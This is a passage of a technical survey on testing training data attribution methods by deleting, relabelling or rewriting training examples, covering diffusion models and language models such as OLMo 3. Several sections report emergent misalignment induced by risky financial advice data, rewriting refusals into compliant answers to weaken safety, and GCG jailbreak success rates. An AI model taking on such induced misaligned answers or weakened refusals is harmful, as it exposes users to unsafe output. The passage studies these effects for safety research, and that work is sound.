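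Repeated retraining is impractical for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the researchers used the tail-patch score instead. Rather than removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, they trained the finished model for one more step on those examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On OLMo-3-7B, the best LoRIF setting scored 0.99%, LoGra 0.55% and feature similarity 0.14%.

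Training on an example again is a different intervention from never having trained on it. If a model has already fully learned a document, training on it once more may not help, even if the model would have failed without it. A high tail-patch score is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of removing an example than a retraining experiment.

### Generating the same image twice

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps. The starting noise determines the picture if the other random choices are fixed. An experimenter can therefore delete the top-ranked training images, retrain, and generate again from the same noise.

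The comparison works only if retraining alone leaves the picture nearly unchanged. Liu, Serrà and colleagues rely on this property, which they call seed consistency, in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). When they deleted a third of the training images at random, the similarity between the old and new pictures fell by only 2% to 3%.

Another option is to keep the original picture and measure how well the retrained model removes noise from it. This denoising loss is the usual output for the LDS on diffusion models. Liu and colleagues object that the loss can change without the generated picture changing much. Their own method, TID, estimates how far removing a training image z would move the model's output on noisy versions of the query q. In simplified form, the score is

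score(z) = E ‖ F(q + noise) − F₋z(q + noise) ‖²,

where F is the trained model, F₋z is the model without z, and E is an average over amounts and draws of noise. The method estimates this from gradients, without retraining. When the experimenters used gradients of the denoising loss instead of the output, TID's result on their removal test fell from 0.835 to 0.757, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than random deletion.

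This supports their objection, but only for changes in the generated images. The test measured those changes, so a score designed to predict them had an advantage. A score that uses the loss might still predict the loss better, which would be another specification mismatch of the kind Li and colleagues describe.

The distance between two pictures shows how much they differ but, unlike a change in loss, not which is better. A deletion that repairs a distorted face therefore counts as much as one that ruins a good one. The square in TID's score also discards the sign, so the method selects influential training images whether they are helpful or harmful.

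### A separate removal set for each image

In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 60 randomly generated images. For each one, they deleted the 1,000 top-ranked training images, retrained the model from scratch and generated the image again. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each CIFAR-2 test therefore removed a fifth of the training data.

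Their ranking, NDA, never uses the trained model. It starts from a formula for the ideal denoiser. Suppose a noisy image x was made by multiplying a training image by a and adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 − a². The ideal denoiser's best guess at the original is an average of all the training images, in which image z has a weight proportional to

exp( −‖x − a·z‖² / 2(1 − a²) ).

Training images close to the noisy picture get most of the weight. An exact denoiser of this kind would only reproduce its training data, so NDA applies the formula to small patches instead of whole images. For each training image, it adds up the weights of the best-matching patches over the whole picture and averages the totals over five noise levels. In effect, this is nearest-neighbour removal with a similarity measure from the theory of diffusion models.

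The baselines were random deletion, similarity of CLIP features (CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions), and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK adapted to diffusion models. The order of the two best methods depended on the measure:

| Measure | Larger change means | NDA | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance, CIFAR-2 | Higher | 8.43 | 7.68 |
| Pixel distance, CelebA | Higher | 14.38 | 13.18 |
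| CLIP similarity, CIFAR-2 | Lower | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CLIP similarity, CelebA | Lower | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Removing the images chosen by CLIP features moved the pixels less, by 6.68 and 10.30.

NDA led on pixel distance, and D-TRAK led very slightly on CLIP similarity. NDA ranks training images by the pixel differences between patches, so a pixel-based measure may favour it. D-TRAK also had the higher LDS on generated images (18.8% against 15.9% for CIFAR-2, and 16.8% against 13.9% for CelebA). These results therefore support Zhao and colleagues' more modest conclusion that a ranking made without the model can come close to a gradient method, but they do not establish that either method finds more influential images.

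Pixel distance can also differ from the change a viewer would notice. It may be large when a retrained model draws the same face a few pixels to the left, and small when the model draws a different person with the same pose, hair and background.

### One removal set for twenty images

Liu and colleagues reduced the number of retraining runs by deleting data for many queries at once. They generated 20 pictures, found the top-ranked 2% of training images for each, deleted all of these images and retrained once. They repeated this with six seeds on the datasets CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (paintings in ten styles) and MS-COCO (photographs with captions).

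They measured the result with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a picture regenerated after a method's deletions resembles its original less than a picture regenerated after random deletions does. Suppose three pictures have similarities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 after the method's deletions, and 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95 after random ones. The method's value is lower in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means that the two kinds of deletion are indistinguishable by this measure. This AUC is unrelated to the area under a brittleness curve.

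The experimenters used four measures of similarity. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. SSCD uses features from a network trained to detect copied images, and LPIPS uses network features to approximate how different two images look to people. CLIP features mostly reflect what an image shows. In the results below, the first three columns are averages over all four measures.

| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | MS-COCO, SSIM only | MS-COCO, CLIP only |
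|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| DINO features | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.811 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.788 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | 0.738 | 0.748 |

DAS is another gradient method. MUCS fine-tunes the model to forget the query, then checks which training images the model handles differently. TIDE is a small network that approximates TID's rankings and takes only milliseconds per query.

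On MS-COCO, DINO features ranked sixth of the seven methods by SSIM and first by CLIP. Their lead over TID on the CLIP measure is within the standard errors of about 0.03, but their rise from sixth place is less likely to be noise. A plausible reason for it is that DINO and CLIP both represent the content of an image. Deleting the training images with the most similar content changes what the new picture shows, and that change shows up most strongly in a measure of content. The appropriate measure, and the method that ranks first, could therefore differ between a dispute over a copied composition and one over a borrowed subject.

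The AUC also doesn't measure how much the images changed. TIDE and MUCS both scored 0.850 on ArtBench-10, but MUCS's deletions lowered the average similarity by 16.4%, compared with 13.7% for TIDE's.

### What the shared removal set changes

Twenty lists, each containing 2% of the data, would cover 40% if they didn't overlap. With random lists, the expected share deleted is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33.2%, which matches the experiment. Deleting the attribution methods' lists removed only 21% to 32%, because those lists overlapped more. Liu and colleagues describe the random control as equally sized, which is true of each query's list but not of the combined set.

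Random deletion therefore removed more data than any method did, which makes the methods' results more convincing. But the methods also deleted different amounts of data, so they are harder to compare with each other. On ArtBench-10, CLIP features deleted 20.7% of the images and TID deleted 28.5%, so part of TID's lead could come from the larger deletion. Deletion size cannot be the main explanation in general, because on CIFAR-10 D-TRAK deleted more images than DAS and still changed the pictures less.

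Pooling the lists also makes the test less able to detect whether a method matched each ranking to the right query. If a method swapped the lists for a picture of a ship and a picture of a dog, the combined set would be the same, and so would the test result. Deleting each list separately, as Zhao and colleagues did, would expose the mistake, but it takes 60 retraining runs per method and dataset instead of six.

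TIDE's AUC on CIFAR-10 also rose with the removal budget, from 0.784 with lists of 1% to 0.858 at 2%, 0.910 at 3% and 0.938 at 5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the slower growth after 3% might mean that influence hardly extends further down the list, but growth also has to slow as the AUC approaches its maximum of 1. At 5%, random lists would together remove about 64% of the dataset, and a model trained on the rest may differ from the original in many ways unrelated to any single query.

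### Deleting a whole style

A stricter control for image generators is balanced random deletion, which removes the same number of images from each category. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used it in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (2026) on a set of paintings in two styles, ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) and post-impressionism. They deleted every example of one style, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained after deleting the same total number of images, half from each style.

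Their measure was the error in predicting the noise in held-out paintings. They gave all the models the same noisy images, so differences in the noise could not affect the comparison. Write L for the average error, D for the model without style c, and R for the model after random deletion. The effect specific to the style is

[ L(D, style c) − L(R, style c) ] − [ L(D, other style) − L(R, other style) ].

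The result was 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism. Both are positive, so removing a style damaged that style more than the other, relative to random deletion.

Both brackets can contribute to this result. A model without ukiyo-e is trained on all the post-impressionist paintings, while the randomly reduced model is trained on only half of them. The first model may therefore do better on post-impressionism, which would make the second bracket negative and raise the total. A total of 0.0013 could come from a rise of 0.0008 on the deleted style and a fall of 0.0005 on the other.

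The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the error is averaged over pixels, a model that always predicts zero noise has an error of 1, and the style effect is about a thousandth of that. The ArtBench experiments fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a large image generator already trained on a great deal of art, and that pretraining may have kept the effect small, as it may have with Llama.

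Zhang and colleagues point out that this experiment does not evaluate an attribution ranking. In a second experiment, they deleted the images ranked highest by their own method, CADT, retrained repeatedly, and compared the results with runs after balanced random deletion. CADT's deletions moved the training path further and in a more consistent direction than random deletion did, and shifted the distribution of the final models. They show these differences in plots but give no numerical effect size. A shift in the model's parameters also does not show that any particular picture would change, since many different parameter settings can produce nearly the same output.

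### Choosing a threshold

Perplexity and image distance have no natural threshold like a classifier's zero margin. An experimenter can show that removing one ranking's top examples causes a larger shift than removing another's. But to say how many examples a generated picture depended on, the experimenter must first decide how different the new picture has to be to count as changed.

One way to set a threshold is to measure how much the picture changes when random examples are removed. The experimenter could delete many random sets of the same size, retrain and regenerate the picture after each deletion, and record the distance that only 5% of these pictures exceed. Deleting a ranking's top examples would count as changing the picture if the average distance over several seeds was above that value. The experimenter could then again plot the share of queries changed against the removal budget.

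Such a threshold depends on the training recipe, unlike a classifier's zero margin, which is fixed. If training becomes noisier, random deletions produce larger distances and the threshold rises, so the same picture appears to depend on more examples. The threshold also changes with the distance measure, so the number of training images that must be removed to reach it could be 200 by SSIM and 2,000 by CLIP for the same picture.

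The choice of seeds also affects the threshold. Liu and colleagues retrain with the same seed as the original model, which reduces ordinary variation and makes small effects easier to detect. The result then applies to that training run, as in the single-model attribution of *MAGIC*. An experimenter could measure how much a picture depends on the training seed by retraining on the full data with new seeds and generating from the same noise. If those pictures differ from the original as much as the pictures generated after a targeted deletion do, the deletion has not shown that the original picture depended on the removed images.

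## When removal does little: relabelling, rewriting and behaviours spread over the data

Deleting the top-ranked examples sometimes changes almost nothing. The ranking may be poor, or changing the prediction may require removing more examples than the experimenter tried. Deletion may also be too weak an edit. Deleting a horse image only removes what the network learned from it, while changing its label to "deer" also trains the network towards a different prediction.

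A null result on its own fits all of these explanations, so experimenters need other experiments to tell them apart.

### Fine-tuning data whose removal changed little

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a study of the open language model OLMo 3 7B. They started from a version of the model that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a later stage that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

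The study covered seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning. Among them were bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal on political questions, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and another language model scored the answers. Four kinds of ranking scored the training examples:

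- EK-FAC influence functions;
- a probe, which is a logistic regression on the model's activations that separates responses showing the behaviour from responses that don't;
- an activation method, which compares how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a training example and on questions that bring out the behaviour;
- a language model acting as judge, which read each example and rated how far it might encourage the behaviour.

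Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of each ranking, retrained, and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random. In a second round, they deleted the top 25%. For most behaviours, the targeted deletions did no better than the random ones. Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge worked best on it.

For both-sides framing, the experimenters also deleted progressively more of the judge's top-ranked examples. The behaviour became rarer, but it declined just as much under random deletion. Without that control, the decline would have looked like evidence that the ranking worked. A model fine-tuned on less data probably behaves less like an assistant in general.

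Deleting the probe's top examples for "refers to ethical frameworks" sharply reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model's scores on every other behaviour were also similar to those of the model before fine-tuning, so the run had apparently failed to turn the model into an assistant. It helps to measure several behaviours after each deletion, because measuring only the target would have made this drop look like evidence that the ranking was right.

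The most surprising result is for validating feelings. Deleting 2,500 of the 25,000 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) combine the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern". The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influence, so its list could have missed some of those 50. A simple check would be to find them by keyword search, delete them and retrain.

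### A control with a known source

To test whether their rankings could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture produces emergent misalignment, but training on the harmless half alone does not. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each ranking, they deleted the 6,000 top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured the share of misaligned answers.

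| Ranking | Financial examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and deleting them removed the misalignment. EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better than random deletion. Each percentage comes from 800 answers, so that gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not counting the noise from retraining.

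The number of bad examples left in the data does not fully explain the results. The activation method left 1,942 financial examples and EK-FAC left 1,751, yet the model retrained after the activation method's removals gave half as many misaligned answers. The activation method may have removed examples that contributed more to the misalignment, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

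This control changes how informative each null result in the main study is. EK-FAC failed even where a removable source existed, so its failure on bold formatting is little evidence about whether bold formatting has a removable source. The failures of the judge and the probe are more informative. But risky financial advice is a distinct subject that is easy to spot, and the deletion budget equalled the size of the bad source, so the control doesn't show that the judge could find examples that only faintly encourage a style of answering.

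Gradient rankings also vary between models on this kind of task. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of the harmful answers a model gives after training on insecure code. The resulting score ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model (chance is 50%).

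### Behaviours that unrelated data bring out

If a behaviour depended on a small set of examples, a model trained without any of them should lack it. Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. The political lean, the both-sides framing and most of the other behaviours still appeared. Bold formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker than after full fine-tuning, and refusal did not increase.

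For refusal, they also ran the reverse experiment, adding the examples ranked in the top 25% by the judge or the probe to the coding data, and refusal returned. Together, the two experiments are much stronger evidence that these examples mattered than either alone, because removing them weakened the behaviour and adding them to unrelated data produced it.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviours. The fine-tuning data may teach them in tiny amounts spread over nearly every example, including the coding problems. Or the model may have had these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any assistant-style data will bring out.

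The experimenters think the evidence for OLMo 3 favours the persona explanation. The model's mid-training data include Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and responses that its developers also used to build much of the later fine-tuning set. When the experimenters took the model from before fine-tuning and made it begin its reasoning with "Okay", its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal, and matched them on some. On this account, the search for a small removal set in the fine-tuning data was bound to fail, because the examples that taught the behaviour were in an earlier training stage.

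This account does not fit validating feelings well. A considerable gap remained after the "Okay" prompt. In another test, the experimenters cut off a fine-tuned model's response just before the behaviour appeared and let each model continue it. The results suggested that fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings. Yet deleting the top-ranked examples did not remove the behaviour, so the examples responsible may be numerous and redundant, or the rankings may have missed them.

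To reduce the role of mid-training, Rosser and Lee repeated the deletions for two behaviours on a model that had finished only pretraining. Targeted deletion worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings at 10% deletion. This somewhat supports the persona explanation, but models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the drop could again reflect weaker fine-tuning.

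The small scale of the fine-tuning also limits the results. The model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version its developers released. A full run would use a hundred times as much data and could change every weight, so the model might learn more deeply a behaviour that the small run merely brings out. Deletion could then have a larger effect.

### Deletions that do work in language models

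The deletions that have clear effects tend to concern something more specific than a general style. *LoRIF* ranks the whole training corpus of GPT-2 small, about 233,000 examples, separately for each query text. Deleting the top 128 examples and retraining raised the query's perplexity by 0.87 to 0.90, depending on which of two gradient rankings *LoRIF* used. Deleting the 128 lowest-scored examples lowered it by 0.06 to 0.07. In the WikiText-2 experiment by Pan and colleagues, deleting a tenth of the data raised perplexity by at most 0.06. The models and data differ, but the results probably differ mainly because *LoRIF* chose its deletions for a particular passage, while Pan and colleagues chose theirs for a whole test set.

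Knowledge of a subject can also depend on identifiable data. Coding problems may bring out an assistant's manner, but they do not contain facts about pathogens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text about biological risks out of pretraining data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject. The models improved on a test of hazardous biology, but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

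Removing training data appears able to strengthen safety behaviour as well as weaken it. Reddy and colleagues started from the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 and deleted the 20% whose gradients aligned most closely with those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to attack. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, fell by up to 22%. This agrees with Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is an exception, but here the gradient ranking did better than a language-model judge. That is probably because much of the data that weakens safety looks harmless, such as failed tool use and arithmetic told as stories, so a judge that reads the text has difficulty identifying it. Risky financial advice is easier to recognise.

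### Changing labels instead of deleting images

An experimenter who suspects that deletion is too weak can relabel the top-ranked examples instead. Ilyas and colleagues did this with the 300 CIFAR-10 test images and datamodel rankings from their removal test. For each test image, they found the wrong class with the highest average logit across about 10,000 networks. They gave that label to the top 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 training images in the ranking, then retrained and estimated the crossing point as they had for removal.

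Mislabelling 35 or fewer training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images, whereas deletion took about 250. Ilyas and colleagues explain that deleting a small set of images flips a prediction only if those images were necessary for the correct answer, but mislabelling them can flip it even if they weren't, because consistent wrong labels supply new evidence for the wrong class.

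Relabelling training images can change a prediction even when deleting the same images would not. Suppose a classifier assigns each photograph the most common label among the 11 training images closest to it, and the 500 images closest to the query are all horses. Relabelling six of the nearest 11 as deer flips the prediction. Deleting those six has no effect, because the next six horses take their places. The data support is large, since at least 495 images must be deleted to change the prediction.

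Neural networks do not literally count neighbours, but gradients suggest a similar asymmetry. In logistic regression with two classes, an example with features x, label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p for class 1 has the loss gradient (p − y)x. Take an example with label 1. Deleting it changes the sum of the training gradients by (1 − p)x. Changing its label to 0 replaces (p − 1)x with px, which changes the sum by x. Relabelling therefore has

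1 / (1 − p)

times the effect of deletion, at least for a small change. The ratio is 2 for an example that the model finds ambiguous (p = 0.5), 10 at p = 0.9 and 50 at p = 0.98. A model that fits an example well gets little further push from it, so deleting the example withdraws little. A false label on the same example produces a large error that training then works to reduce.

Which ranking looks best also depends on whether the training examples are removed or relabelled. Singla and colleagues ran both tests on their 100 CIFAR-10 queries. For the relabelling test, they gave training images the query's second most likely class as their new label.

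| Ranking | Networks used for the scores | Flipped with fewer than 30 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 300,000 | 50% |
| MoCo with exemplar SVM | 1 | 47% |
| TRAK | 100 | 20% |

Datamodels estimated from 300,000 networks clearly beat the MoCo similarity ranking when images were removed. MoCo's estimated support was as small as the datamodels' for only 14 of the 100 queries. When images were mislabelled instead, the two rankings performed almost equally, and MoCo found the smaller set for 32 queries. Planting a false signal near the query requires images that resemble it, which a similarity ranking finds. Knowing which images the network depends on helps less. A mislabelling test is therefore a weaker check on attribution scores than a removal test, although it flips more predictions.

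### Relabelling in text classifiers

For convex models, Yang, Xu and Yu adapted the first removal algorithm of Yang, Jain and Wallace to estimate the effect of switching labels instead of deleting examples. They compared the sets it found with those from both removal algorithms. The table gives average set sizes for logistic regressions trained on data without added errors.

| Task | First removal algorithm | Second removal algorithm | Relabelling | Share of training set relabelled |
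|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 965 | 440 | 67 | 0.3% |
| Movie reviews | 713 | 637 | 139 | 2.0% |
| Hate speech | 769 | 412 | 49 | 0.5% |

The abstract says that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction, but retraining confirmed a flip for only 39% to 87% of test examples, depending on the task and features. For essay grades with word-count features, the method found a set of points to relabel for 77% of essays, and retraining confirmed a flip for 40%. The removal algorithms had found sets for only 12%. Relabelling could therefore be tested on many confident predictions for which the removal algorithms had found no set to test.

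On movie reviews with the same kind of features, however, the relabelling algorithm found a set for every query, but relabelling those sets flipped only 72% of the predictions, while nearly every set from the removal algorithms had worked. A likely reason is that removal has a safety margin, because deletion changes the Hessian and summed influences therefore usually underestimate its effect. Relabelling has no such margin in logistic regression, where the Hessian depends on the features and the predicted probabilities but not on the labels.

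Smaller sets are not necessarily better explanations. Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately flipped 30% of the training labels, then looked for sets of examples whose removal or relabelling would correct misclassified test examples. For loan defaults, 63% of the examples chosen by the second removal algorithm had wrong labels. Only 34% of those chosen for relabelling did, barely above the 30% in the data as a whole. The other two-thirds had correct labels that the method would have made wrong. For hate speech, 87% of the examples chosen for relabelling had wrong labels, slightly more than for removal, so the problem depends on the task. Someone contesting a loan decision has a much stronger case if reversing it means correcting false records rather than falsifying true ones.

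### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Generated text has no class label to switch, but an experimenter can replace a training example's response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared replacing responses with deleting the same examples. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) had used a similar design, deleting the top-ranked examples in one experiment and randomising their labels in another.

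Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tulu 3. The behaviour of interest was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions and took 1,600 from each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data. The "helpful" end contains examples that the scores predict will encourage abstention, and the "harmful" end those predicted to discourage it. They then made four kinds of edit, with random sets of the same size as controls:

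- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight in the training loss;
- replacing their responses with statements of abstention;
- replacing their responses with statements of willingness to comply.

Every run used the same order of training data. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects that did not reliably exceed those of random sets, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Varying the weight or the number of examples produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting examples had larger effects in the intended direction, and these grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200.

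The next table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training with 1,600 responses rewritten as abstentions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples | "Helpful" end | "Harmful" end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting ranked examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in every model, so the ranking was informative, but it did not clearly identify which examples caused the model to abstain. Rewriting worked well on examples from either end of the ranking, although the scores predict opposite effects for the two ends. Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends tend to involve questions that are hard or impossible to answer. An example in which the model confidently answers such a question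 scores as harmful, and changing its response to an abstention trains the model to abstain instead.

They repeated the comparison for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. Higher scores in the table mean safer behaviour on HarmBench and WildGuard, two tests built from harmful requests. The ranked examples are those whose attribution scores predict that they will encourage refusal.

| Edit to 1,600 examples | HarmBench, ranked | HarmBench, random | WildGuard, ranked | WildGuard, random |
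|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.677 |

A removal test alone would have made this ranking look worthless, since deleting the ranked examples lowered the HarmBench score by 0.016 and deleting random ones lowered it by 0.035. Rewriting the ranked examples to comply lowered it by 0.425, twice as much as rewriting random ones. But rewriting random examples also has a large effect. On a third test, which used disguised harmful requests, compliant rewriting reduced the score from 0.792 to 0.334 with ranked examples and to 0.346 with random ones, so the ranking added almost nothing.

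Luo and colleagues describe the ranked examples as having intervention leverage, meaning that changing what they teach changes the model's behaviour a lot. (This is unrelated to the leverage h of an example in a regression.) An example can have a lot of leverage without being necessary, like the six relabelled horses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an example is a different kind of change from the small change in weight that influence functions assume. In their experiments, the scores did poorly at choosing examples to remove, which is the intervention closest to the scores' definition, but well at choosing examples to rewrite. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which responses to rewrite, but this does not make them good explanations of the original model.

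### Reading a null result

When deletion does no better than a random control, the experimenter can narrow down the reason with further runs.

| Further experiment | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known source, rank and delete | Behaviour remains, and much of the source is still in the data | The ranking is poor |
| Test the model before fine-tuning | Behaviour is already there | An earlier training stage taught it |
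| Train on an unrelated part of the data | Behaviour appears | The support is spread out, or almost any data bring the behaviour out |
| Add the top-ranked examples to that part | Behaviour appears only after the addition | The examples can teach the behaviour, but others may replace them |
| Rewrite ranked and random examples | Ranked examples have the larger effect | The ranking found leverage, though not necessarily causes |

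Rewriting can fail too. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Training on the edited responses directly teaches the model to write without bold, so a weak edit is a less plausible explanation here than it is for deletion. The result is consistent with the model having already learned the habit in mid-training, but it is surprising enough to need replication on the full fine-tuning set.

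Validating feelings remains the hardest case, because fine-tuning seems to teach it, yet deleting the top-ranked examples did not remove it. Replacing the top-ranked responses with ones that go straight to the user's problem, and doing the same to a random set, would show whether the rankings had at least found examples that affect the behaviour more than random ones do. If neither edit reduced the behaviour, even with every validating phrase gone, it would probably depend on something more general than the examples that display it.
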